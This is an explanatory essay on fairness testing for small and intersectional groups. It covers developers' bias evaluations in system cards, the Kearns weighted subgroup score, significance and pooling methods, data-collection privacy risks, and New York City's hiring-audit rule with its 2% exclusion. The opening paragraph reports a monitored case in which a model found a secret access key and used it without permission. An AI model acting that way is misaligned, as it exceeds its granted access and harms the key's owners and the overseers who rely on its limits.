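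OpenAI does pay attention to rates this low when it thinks the harm is serious. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and had an automated monitor look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases, or 0.063%. In one, the model found a secret access key and used it without permission. OpenAI called the rate very low but still published the count and described individual cases.

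### What developers publish now

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 includes a version of the name test. The user gives a name, such as Ashley or Brian, and then asks for something like a fairytale. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rates the difference between the answers to female and male names. The card describes no comparison by race and gives a single overall score for each model. OpenAI may have left race out because the judge's ratings were weaker there, but it gives no reason.

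The test has just over 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because an older model, GPT-4o mini, had often answered them with stereotypes. OpenAI considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the bias in typical use. Hard prompts make sense when the ordinary rate of stereotyped answers is below one in 1,000, because a random sample would mostly contain answers with nothing wrong. But these prompts target the weaknesses of one older model, and a newer model may have others. A prompt that brings out stereotypes about women also may not bring out stereotypes about Roma people.

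The GPT-6 Astra card, published in September 2026, has no bias evaluation in its first nine sections, which run from training data to the monitoring of the model's reasoning. The tenth section deals with severe risks such as cyberattacks. The company may have run a bias evaluation without reporting it.

In its summary of results in the June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the two models perform much like their predecessors on prompts about "bias and integrity". It says the same of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5. These summaries compare new models with old ones, and a new model can match its predecessor because both fail the same small group.

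Some developers also use BBQ, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models) that covers more groups than the name test. The model reads about two people from different groups and answers a question such as which of them uses drugs. The text contains the answer to only some of the questions, and for the rest the model should say that it cannot tell. The questions cover nine social categories, including disability, religion and gender identity. In its card for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks online, OpenAI compared the agent's BBQ results with those of an earlier model. But a single pooled score could again hide a bad result in a category with few questions.

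### Reasons to start with gender and race

Researchers have good reasons to test gender first. Most first names suggest a gender, so one comparison covers most of the people who use a chatbot. Lists of names already exist, and the judge's ratings match people's well. Eloundou and colleagues describe testing for name bias as a necessary first step and think this bias may correlate with others that are harder to measure. If so, reducing name bias would also help groups that nobody has tested.

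Their own results give some reason to doubt this. Harmful gender stereotypes were most common with White-sounding names and least common with Asian-sounding ones. Race scored worse than gender in travel, contrary to the general pattern. If biases differ this much between gender and race, a good score on gender is weak evidence about disability.

Keeping a test fixed also lets developers compare models across releases. If OpenAI changed the groups with every release, nobody could tell whether a new model had improved. But a developer can add new comparisons while keeping the old one. The comparisons are also less reliable than they look, since Truong and colleagues point out that different tests of supposedly the same bias can give contradictory results. They describe current choices about which fairness problems to measure as ad hoc, and warn that arbitrary choices can create a false sense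 of security.

Group size doesn't explain some of the gaps well. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, observes that fairness research generally treats race as Black or White and gender as man or woman. Yet other racial groups in the United States are often large enough for the existing methods. Wang argues that researchers often measure whatever is easy to implement. On this view, fitting a neglected group into an existing test can be worthwhile, because researchers might never build a separate one.

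Wang also describes a prominent benchmark that took 16 stereotypes, such as the claim that women should not work in science and technology, and applied each one to every group on its list. This produced the sentence that Asians should not work in science and technology, which is close to the opposite of the usual stereotype about them. A model that rejects this sentence passes a test that has little to do with how people stereotype Asians. Adding a small group's name to a template has the same weakness. The group then appears in the results, and readers may assume that someone has looked into the harms its members face.

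There are too many groups to write a suitable test for each, particularly once groups combine. Wang proposes choosing groups according to the setting and the purpose of the test. When the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced intersectionality, she compared only Black and White women and men, which was enough to make her point. Someone who wants to show that a supposedly fair model discriminates may need only one group. A developer deciding whether to release a chatbot to a billion people needs more, but can still start with the groups that a bad answer would harm most.

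OpenAI runs separate tests for users under 18 because some risks may affect them more severely, according to the GPT-6 Astra card. The tests cover six kinds of content, including self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content, and use difficult examples based on real conversations. They check whether the model keeps to age-appropriate limits and do not compare the answers teenagers get with those adults get. But OpenAI began with harms that are worse for this group and then wrote tests for them. It could do the same for a group of any size if it knew which harms to look for.

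## A fairness test that weights each group by its size

In the name test, a group's size had no direct effect on its score, but one well-known fairness test from machine learning research includes size in its formula. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* to protect intersectional groups, which a system can treat badly even when its results look fair for each attribute separately.

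Kearns and colleagues give an example in which race and gender each split a population in half, and a system accepts all Black men and all white women but nobody else. It accepts 50% of men, women, Black people and white people, so checking either attribute alone reveals no disparity, even though the system rejects every Black woman. They call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. It also happens outside invented examples. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments in which common methods for making systems fairer often met their targets for single attributes but still left substantial gaps for intersectional groups.

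### Share multiplied by gap

To run the test, a team chooses a collection of groups and a tolerance. The system passes if every group g in the collection satisfies

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ,

where α(g) is the group's share of the population, β(g) is the gap between the group's acceptance rate and the overall acceptance rate, and γ is the tolerance. A second version compares false positive rates, meaning how often people who should get a negative decision get a positive one. In that version, α counts only the group members who should get a negative decision. The same arithmetic works for accuracy or any other rate.

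The product is the number of acceptances a group is missing, as a share of all applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the system accepts 50% of them, but only 48% of a group of 5,000. The group has 2,400 acceptances, 100 fewer than at the average rate. Those 100 are 1% of all applicants, which matches the group's score of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The score is therefore one measure of total harm, and it counts every missing acceptance as equally bad.

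### What a tolerance of 0.01 allows

| Group's share of the population | Largest gap that passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points |
| 20% | 5 points |
| 10% | 10 points |
| 2% | 50 points |
| 1% or less | any gap |

A 2-point gap for half the population scores about the same as complete failure for 1% of it. If the system works for everyone except that 1%, the average is 99%, so the group's gap is 99 points and its score is 0.0099. Smaller groups have no protection at this tolerance, because even complete failure gives them a passing score. Group B, with 2,000 of a million users, could never score above 0.002. A team could lower the tolerance until B could fail the test, but it would then have to keep the gap for half the population below 0.4 points.

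The unprotected groups can be much larger than 1% when a system accepts few people. If an employer hires 10% of applicants, no group's hiring rate can fall more than 10 percentage points below the average. If a group makes up 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, the employer could then reject every member and still pass, because the group would score only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

### Why small groups are hard to measure

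Kearns and colleagues write that a fairness test has to make allowances for small groups and small gaps because it works from a limited sample. They added the weight for this reason, not because they thought small groups mattered less. The test also needs a limit on which groups count, since any imperfect system is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong.

The standard error is how far a measured rate typically falls from the true one because of chance in who was sampled. For an accuracy of p measured on n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the measured accuracy is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.014 for a group of 1,000 people and 0.10 for a group of 20. At 95% confidence, the true accuracy is within about 3 percentage points of 70% for the larger group, but could be anywhere from about 48% to 85% for the smaller one.

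Groups get this small quickly as a team adds attributes. Each new yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations, so 10 attributes give 1,024 and 20 give more than a million. If 100,000 people were spread evenly over 1,024 combinations, each group would have about 98 people. With a million combinations, most groups would be empty.

Real populations are less even. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women in the sample, 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Race, age and gender together made 32 groups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 people. A group of 25 is 0.5% of this sample, so at a tolerance of 0.01 nearly half the groups could never fail the Kearns test.

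Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time for everyone, and a team tests it on 1,024 groups of 20 people each. If the team flags any group in which the system gets 10 or fewer people right, it will flag about 49 groups by chance. To make even one false alarm unlikely, the team would have to flag only groups in which the system gets 5 or fewer people right.

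Multiplying by a group's share of the sample lets a team measure the score about as precisely for a tiny group as for a large one, because the score becomes a count of people divided by the whole sample. Kearns and colleagues show that the data required grow roughly in line with the number of attributes, not the number of groups. Going from 10 attributes to 20 multiplies the combinations by about 1,000 but only doubles the data needed.

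### More weight than the statistics require

The sampling problem justifies a smaller penalty for small groups than the one in the formula. Standard error shrinks with the square root of a group's size, so it is about seven times as large for 20 people as for 1,000, and a gap seven times as large is equally strong evidence of a problem. But the Kearns score weights each group in proportion to its size, so the gap for the group of 20 has to be 50 times as large to score the same.

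The weight also depends on the group's share of the population, while the uncertainty depends on how many of its members the team has tested. If a company has records for a million users, a group of 1,000 is 0.1% of them. The company can measure the system's accuracy for that group to within about 3 points, so it would clearly detect a complete failure. But the group's score would still be at most 0.001, so even a company with perfect information about every user would pass a system that failed this group entirely.

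*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares the Kearns score with statistical tests on two standard datasets, one on whether criminal defendants reoffend and the other on people's incomes. The researchers split each dataset at random 20 times, trained a model each time and examined every combination of race, age and sex. No single cut-off on the Kearns score separated the groups with a statistically significant gap from those without one.

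Size also affects which problems get fixed. Kearns and colleagues describe a training method that works like a game between two players, in which an auditor looks for the group that violates the test most and a learner adjusts the system in response. Because the auditor ranks groups by the weighted score, it can pick a large group with a small gap before a small group with a large one. Training for the worst-served group whatever its size is a separate approach. The search is still useful. In the worst case no efficient method can find the most mistreated group, but the researchers found that ordinary learning methods could do it well enough on a real dataset with 18 protected attributes.

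### Three objections

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* sets out conditions that a test of intersectional groups should meet. Three of them pose problems for weighting by size. One, minimal justice, concerns whether small groups get any protection. A test does not meet this condition if it passes a system no matter how badly the system treats a group that makes up 0.9% of the population. There may also be many such groups. A hundred separate groups of that size would make up 90% of the population, and each would be too small to make the system fail the test on its own.

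Consistent conceptualisation requires fairness to mean the same thing for every group. Under the Kearns test, a 5-point gap in acceptance rates is a violation for a group that makes up 30% of the population, with a score of 0.015, but acceptable for one that makes up 10%, with a score of 0.005. People in the smaller group have the same reduced chance of acceptance but no grounds for complaint under the test. Because the test multiplies the gap by the group's share of the population, a reader who sees only a score of 0.005 cannot tell how large either one is.

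A team could set a maximum gap and a minimum group size separately. It might, for example, allow no gap above 5 points for any group larger than 1% of the population. The limit would then be the same for every group it covered, but groups below the minimum size would still have no protection. New York City's rule that lets hiring audits leave out small categories has a cut-off of this kind.

Incentive compatibility is about what a test encourages developers to do. If a developer calculates a group's share from its own dataset, collecting more data on a small group raises the group's weight and makes the test harder to pass. Suppose a group's acceptance rate is 0.7 below the average and the group makes up 1% of the dataset. Its score is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which is within the tolerance of 0.01. If the developer recruits enough members to bring the group to 20% and the gap stays the same, the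 score rises to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 (the paper's numerical example mistakenly gives this product as 0.014). The system now fails the test at 14 times the tolerance, even though only the dataset has changed.

This objection is easier to answer than the other two. Kearns and colleagues' definition uses a group's share of the population, so a developer who oversamples a group can correct for it. The extra data then don't count against the developer. But they don't help the group, because the model still passes the test when the group is 1% of the population, however thoroughly the developer documents the harm.

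### The optimist's test and the pessimist's test

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* also sketches an alternative based on ordinary hypothesis testing, in which a team starts with an assumption and rejects it only if the data would be very surprising if it were true. In the optimist's test, the team assumes that a system is fair to a group until there is strong evidence against it. In the pessimist's test, the team assumes that the system is unfair until there is strong evidence of fairness. The two tests usually lead to the same conclusion about any large gap when there is plenty of data, but with data on only 20 people, the result depends almost entirely on which assumption the team started from.

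Suppose a system is right 70% of the time overall, and the team accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting its assumption. Under the optimist's test, the team flags a group of 20 only if the system gets 10 or fewer of them right. If the true accuracy for the group is 50%, which is 20 points below average, there is still about a 41% chance that the team won't flag it.

The pessimist's test also needs a definition of unfairness, say an accuracy of 60% or less. The team then clears the system for a group of 20 only if the system gets at least 17 of them right, which is well above its average accuracy. If the system is as accurate for this group as for everyone else, it has only about an 11% chance of being cleared. With hundreds of such groups, the team could not realistically clear any system for all of them.

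The optimist's test also gives developers a reason to stop collecting data, because a developer with very little data on a group will almost never find a problem. The pessimist's test encourages them to collect more, since more data give a fair system a better chance of being cleared. But data cost money, and a small company might drop a useful product because it could not prove that the product was fair to every group. The choice between the tests should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. It seems reasonable to make the developer prove that the system is fair if it can stop benefit payments, but probably not if it recommends films.

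### When no result would be significant

Ferrara and colleagues propose a version of the optimist's test that adapts to group size. It uses a standard formula for large groups and a Bayesian method for small ones. The Bayesian method starts with a neutral guess about the acceptance rates and updates it with the data. This produces a range of plausible gaps, and the test reports a violation if the range excludes zero.

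They also calculate when a group is too small for any result to be statistically significant. If a system rejects half of all people, it has to reject at least nine members of a group of 10 before the test detects a disadvantage. If it rejects 90% of people, the group needs at least 35 members, and at that size the system has to reject all of them. So if a hiring tool rejects 90% of applicants, even rejecting all 20 members of a group would not be significant, because a tool that treated everyone alike would still reject all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). For a group of 35, the figure falls to 2.5%.

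This approach prevents false alarms, but it still favours large groups. On the income data, the test found a significant violation for one large group whose gap was below a common fixed threshold of 10 points, but none for a smaller group whose gap was above it. Both results are statistically correct, because significance measures the strength of the evidence. But a team that fixed only significant gaps would address the large group's smaller gap and ignore the small group's possibly larger one.

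*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group like this as unresolved. A team would report the measured gap, the number of people and the smallest gap detectable in the data. This is more honest than reporting a pass, and the next team can see where to look. Where someone suspects harm, the paper recommends other evidence, including how the decision procedure works, which information it uses and what the organisation has done in practice. For example, if a benefits system stops payments whenever an address does not match a standard format, an investigator does not need to find 1,000 people who live on unnamed roads to see that it will harm them.

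### Borrowing data from other groups

Statisticians have another way to deal with small samples, which is to combine what they know about a group with what they know about others. Official statisticians use similar methods, called small-area estimation, for districts where a survey reached few households. The simplest version moves each group's measured rate towards the average, and moves it further when the group is small. *MESD* (2026), which applies the idea to measures of how stable a system's explanations are, gives the group's own figure a weight of

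n / (n + λ),

where n is the number of people in the group and λ sets how strongly the method pulls towards the average. The average gets the rest of the weight.

Suppose λ is 20, the average accuracy is 70% and the measured accuracy for a group of 20 people is 50%. The two figures get equal weight, so the estimate for the group is 60%. For a group of 1,000 with the same measured accuracy, the estimate is 50.4%. The adjustment makes sense because an extreme result from 20 people is often partly luck.

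Herlihy and colleagues use a more detailed method called structured regression. To estimate how a system performs for Hispanic women over 80, it uses results for Hispanic patients, women and people over 80, along with medical information such as earlier hospital visits. Each intersectional group also gets its own adjustment, which a penalty keeps small unless the data support a larger one. Without the penalty, the method gives the same figures as measuring each group separately, while a very large penalty gives every group the same estimate. The researchers choose a penalty between these extremes by checking which works best on data they have held back.

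The researchers tested structured regression on records of about 74,000 hospital admissions, enough to treat results from the full set as the true values. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, estimated six measures of performance for each group, and compared the estimates with those values. Structured regression was much more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older and simpler pooling methods did about as well as structured regression. The gain in certainty was smaller, with confidence intervals at most 20% narrower. Even with a 20% reduction, an interval from 48% to 85% would still be about 30 points wide.

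Organisations can also pool their test results. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) considers customers who have all bought the same AI model and want to test it on their own users. Each customer may have only a few people from a small group, but together they may have many, and they need to share only summary figures. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict incomes from Californian census data and estimated its error rates by race, sex and age in 50 other states and territories. Pooling roughly halved the typical estimation error compared with using each place's own data, though it made the estimates worse in two of the 50. On speech recognition tasks, it reduced the estimation error by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

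These results provide little evidence about the very smallest groups. Khodak and colleagues needed a reliable true value to check each estimate against, so they left out groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data.

### When a group is unlike the rest

Pooling works because groups usually resemble one another. It can mislead when one does not, and it understates the problem of a small, badly harmed group. Suppose the system in the earlier example really is only 50% accurate for the group of 20. The pooled estimate of 60% then shows only half of the 20-point gap. For a group of six, the same formula gives the group's own figure a weight of only 23%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to less than 5 points.

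Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biased towards finding less disparity, which could make people too optimistic about fairness, and they urge users to look at confidence intervals as well as the estimates. A team that ranks groups by pooled estimates alone will tend to move small groups with severe problems down its list. The benefit is that it will also move down small groups that only looked badly off by chance.

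Drawing on related groups helps only if harms combine predictably. A method can estimate results for Black women from those for Black people and for women if the two disadvantages are additive. Crenshaw's argument for intersectionality was that they may not be. The individual adjustments in structured regression can capture an extra harm, but only with enough data from the intersectional group itself, which the team lacks.

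Herlihy and colleagues ran into this problem when they reanalysed 4,282 recordings that earlier researchers had used to compare five commercial speech recognition systems on Black and white speakers. Structured regression moved the estimated error rates of the groups with the highest and lowest rates, Black men and white women, towards the average. When the researchers treated every recording as independent, they found evidence that the combined effect of race and gender differed from the sum of their separate effects. But the recordings came from only 105 people, and one person's recordings tend to have similar errors. When the researchers counted each speaker once, that evidence disappeared. They concluded that the data could not settle whether such an effect exists.

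A team can guard against some of this by publishing each group's raw result next to the pooled one. If the system was right for 10 of a group's 20 people and the pooled estimate is 60%, readers can see how far data from other groups raised the estimate. The team could also ask people who know the group whether there is reason to expect its results to differ from those of other groups. A pooled estimate for speakers of one dialect is more believable if that dialect resembles those of the other groups in the data.

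### The risks of collecting more data

The most direct remedy is to test more people. To reduce the standard error to 3 percentage points when accuracy is 70%, a team needs about 233 members of a group. If the group makes up 0.2% of users, a random sample would have to include more than 116,000 people to find that many. In practice, the team would have to seek out members of the group and record who belongs to it.

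Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, warn that someone can use such records to discriminate, and that governments increasingly request data that companies hold. In the United States, the authorities could infer a person's immigration status from their country of birth, language and contacts, even if the person never told the company that status. This can lead to detention or deportation. For people who face this risk, a more accurate speech recogniser or chatbot may not be worth appearing in the dataset.

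Removing names protects small groups less than large ones. Only six people in the diabetes sample were Hispanic women over 80. If a report stated that all six had returned to hospital within 30 days, anyone who knew that a particular woman was one of them would learn that she had returned. A report that 11% of a group of 2,689 women had returned would reveal almost nothing about any individual.

Someone who sees only fairness scores may be able to work out who belongs to a group. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (2022) considers developers who cannot see people's race or gender but can ask a compliance team for fairness figures. Suppose a developer asks for a group's acceptance rate, changes the decision for one person and asks again. If the rate changes, that person is in the group. In a group of 1,000 the change is 0.1 percentage points, which rounding would usually hide,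 but in a group of 20 it is 5 points. The paper proposes adding carefully chosen random noise to the answers. This protects people's privacy, but enough noise to hide a 5-point change can also hide a real difference of that size between groups, so the fairness figures lose the most accuracy for the smallest groups.

Organisations may also reuse data for purposes that nobody agreed to. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of PATTERN, a tool that the US government developed in 2019 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020, the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to help decide whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic, a purpose the tool's data had not been meant for.

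Fear of such uses can make the data worse. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer disclosed it. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that disadvantaged communities have long experienced intrusive data collection, often in the name of better services, and have good reason to withhold information. A team that tries to enlarge its sample of a small group may therefore get fewer volunteers, and those who do take part may be those with the least to fear.

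Companies can guess people's attributes instead of asking, but this takes away people's control over how others classify them. It also works badly for small groups. The surname-and-address method that US regulators accept from lenders relies on six census categories, one of which covers all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, so it cannot distinguish between those communities.

Not collecting the data can also harm people. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many US states and localities failed to record patients' race, which hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. Andrus and Villeneuve accept collection in some cases. They recommend clear and limited purposes, strong security, and giving the affected communities a say in what an organisation collects and how it uses the results. They also note that small-scale and qualitative research can uncover unequal treatment.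 An organisation that already works with people in group B could interview 30 of those who lost a benefit payment and look for a common cause, without the company building a list of the other 1,970.

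## New York City's rule that lets hiring audits leave out small categories

New York City's rules for auditing hiring software contain a cut-off based on group size. *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Such tools score, rank or classify job applicants or employees up for promotion. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it the most weight or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them in July 2023.

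### The impact ratio

The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a category's selection rate as the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. It then defines

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category.

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, auditors use the share of each category that scores above the median. They calculate separate ratios for women and men, for the race and ethnicity categories that US employers use in federal reports, and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity.

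Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has called this a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. According to DCWP's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no specific action whatever an audit finds, although other laws still ban discrimination. One of the department's worked examples includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

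### A cut-off from 1979

Section 5-301(d) of New York City's rules lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must then justify the exclusion and publish the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate.

DCWP added this clause after a second round of public comments, held in January 2023. Several comments were about small samples. On the department's page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), the audit company Holistic AI raised the issue, and another company, retrain.ai, asked how much data an audit needs.

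The 2% figure is much older than the hiring software being audited. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, describe the clause as consistent with the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, citing questions and answers about the Guidelines that the EEOC issued in 1979. DCWP also based the audit's calculations on the Guidelines, but did not explain in its notice why it chose 2%.

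### Seven women out of 17

The first worked example in the rules shows what the clause can do. An employer wants to use a tool to screen résumés, and the vendor gives an auditor data from several employers. The data cover 2,571 applicants whose sex and race are known, in 14 intersectional categories. Five of these show the problem:

| Category | Applicants | Share of data | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
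|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 16.0% | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 8.8% | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 1.2% | 15 | 46.9% | 0.898 |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 0.9% | 11 | 45.8% | 0.878 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 0.7% | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

In the example, only Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio below 0.80. They are also the smallest category, so the auditor may leave their ratio out. Every remaining ratio would then meet the four-fifths benchmark. Comparing applicants by race alone wouldn't reveal the problem either, because Native American women and men have a combined ratio of 0.85. The auditor could leave that ratio out too, since the two groups together make up only 1.6% of applicants.

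These numbers can be used to argue for the clause as well as against it. If the tool had selected one more of the 17 Native American women, their ratio would have been about 0.90, whereas one more selection among Black men would have raised their ratio by less than 0.01. Even if the tool had been as likely to select Native American women as white men, it would have picked seven or fewer of the 17 about a quarter of the time, so an employer that rebuilt its hiring process because of this ratio might be reacting to chance.

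The result for Black men is harder to explain by chance. Their selection rate is about 10 points below white men's, nearly as large a gap as for Native American women, but the group is larger, at 226 people. By the same calculation, a result this low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Yet their ratio of 0.806 is just above the benchmark, so the four-fifths rule doesn't flag it, even though the evidence of a problem is much stronger than for Native American women, whom the rule does flag. Leaving out small categories prevents some false alarms, but it doesn't help detect disparities like the one for Black men.

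### Why 2% is a poor test of reliability

The 2% clause has the same weakness as the Kearns test because it uses a group's share of the data, not the number of people in it. In the rules' second example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Four of them (2.4%) are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, so the auditor has to report their ratio. In the first example, the auditor could leave out a ratio based on 32 people.

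Very small categories can also distort the results for everyone else. Three of those four men scored above the median, so their rate was 75%, tied with Hispanic men for the highest. If the fourth had too, their rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75 even though their own rate hadn't changed. This is a good reason for some cut-off, but the 2% clause doesn't provide one.

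With large datasets, by contrast, the clause lets audits leave out categories that are large enough to measure accurately. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, told DCWP that it had received 368,536 applications in one fiscal year. An audit of that many applications could leave out a category with 7,000 of them, though that is enough to measure a selection rate to within little more than one percentage point.

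A minimum number of people would make more statistical sense than a minimum percentage. If the rules required a ratio for every category with at least 30 applicants, the audit in the first example would still include Native Hawaiian women, and the hospital system could not leave out a category of 7,000. But no intersectional category in the second example has more than 20 people, so that audit would report no intersectional ratios. Small employers could end up reporting very little.

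### What auditors have left out

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Because of the 2% clause, audits often gave no impact ratio for Native Hawaiian or Native American applicants. They also cite earlier research by Wright and colleagues, who examined 13 audit reports and found that about 20% of the 386 ratios had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups.

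Audit after audit therefore leaves out the same few groups. If a popular tool disadvantaged Native American applicants everywhere, each audit could leave out their ratio for a defensible statistical reason, and no one reading the ratios would notice the pattern.

Audits do publish unfavourable results for the groups they include. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex, so an audit by sex alone would have missed them.

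Missing data cause a further problem for small categories. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a category could have. If the tool selected s of a category's n known applicants, and x applicants are unknown, its true rate must lie between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

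At the lower limit, all the unknown applicants belong to the category and the tool rejected them; at the upper limit, it selected them all. The city's first example has 250 unknown applicants. The limits are 31% and 70% for white women, but 3% and 96% for Native American women, so they give hardly any information about the smaller group.

Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, but even a few could change a small group's ratio. If two of the 250 were Native American women, about what their share of the known applicants would suggest, the group's ratio could be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.91. Auditors can't guess the unknown applicants' race, as US lenders do, because DCWP does not allow inferred data in these audits.

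### The objection from an audit vendor

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to remove the 2% clause. They argue that the categories an auditor can leave out are often the most vulnerable to algorithmic bias, and that the clause undermines the law's purpose. They work for Eticas, which sells audits and software for complying with this law, so they have a commercial interest in what audits must cover.

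Their census figures show how little chance some groups have of reaching 2%. Native American and Alaska Native women and men each make up 0.11% of New Yorkers, and Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women and men each make up 0.02%. Native American men and women together would have to apply for jobs at about nine times the average rate to make up 2% of an applicant pool that otherwise reflected the city.

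The clause can also affect much larger groups once an auditor divides them by sex. New Yorkers of two or more races are about 3.4% of the population, so they would normally stay in the comparison by race. But the women make up only 1.83% and the men 1.57%, so an auditor could leave both groups, roughly 235,000 people in total, out of the intersectional comparison. The clause therefore allows the most exclusions in the part of the audit meant to catch problems that separate comparisons by race and sex miss.

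The law lets an auditor exclude these groups but doesn't require it, and the auditor still has to publish the category's numbers. In the first example, anyone can divide 41.2% by 52.2% to get the missing ratio of 0.789. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino therefore overstate the law's effect when they write that it "systematically excludes" these groups.

In DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the US Chamber of Commerce asked the city to replace the published selection rates and ratios with "a statement on adverse impact". That would have weakened the duty to disclose by hiding the results for every category, large or small. BABL AI, another audit company, asked for the number of applicants to appear in audits of scoring tools too, because this gives readers some idea of how uncertain a ratio is. The final rule requires these audits to include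 that number.

Still, publishing the figures helps only if someone finds them and does the arithmetic, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to do either. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no public collection of the audits run by the city, and their six-person team spent hundreds of hours finding the audits and extracting the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

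Disclosure can also expose people, because a selection rate of 0% for a category of two reveals that the tool rejected both.

### Combining employers or years

Combining data from several employers can give better figures for small categories. The rules already allow this if an employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool before. ADP, which supplies payroll and hiring software, welcomed the arrangement because separate audits would burden small and medium-sized businesses.

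Suppose ten employers each have 17 Native American women among their applicants, and the tool selects 70 of the 170. The selection rate is still 41.2%, as in the city's example, but chance is now a poor explanation. If the tool were as likely to select these women as white men, a rate this low would occur less than 1% of the time.

However, combining data does not bring the group over the 2% threshold. If Native American women are 0.7% of every employer's applicants, they are also 0.7% of the combined data. The auditor could still leave out their ratio, even if it were based on 170 people instead of 17. Pooling would help under the city's rule only if the auditor chose to report the ratio or the city replaced the percentage with a minimum number of people.

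Pooling can also hide what one employer does. Suppose nine of the ten employers each select eight of their 17 Native American women, and the tenth rejects all 17 of its own. The combined rate is 72 of 170, or 42.4%. If white men's rate is still 52.2%, the ratio is 0.81, which meets the benchmark. This could happen because employers using the same tool often set different score thresholds. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Several companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, seem to have posted results from the same analyses. An employer could reduce this problem by publishing its own figures next to the pooled ones.

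Auditors can also combine several years of data, since DCWP sets no time limit. If a tool hasn't changed, three years of applications give about three times as much evidence on each small category as one year does. If the tool has changed, the older results may describe software no longer in use. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would allow only data from the last 12 months that is relevant to New York. That would make audits more current and easier to compare, but it would shrink the samples for the small groups they want audits to include.

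Auditors can also run made-up applications through the tool, with as many applicants from a small category as they want. The rules let an audit rely on such test data only when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. An auditor can still add a test for a small group voluntarily, because the requirements are minimums. But the quality of test data varies widely. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats anyone.

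### Groups the audit never covers

The audit doesn't have to cover disability, age or pregnancy, and nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed covered only the required categories. Disabled people and older workers far outnumber Native Americans in New York, so group size doesn't explain these omissions. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying had helped keep the law focused on race and sex.

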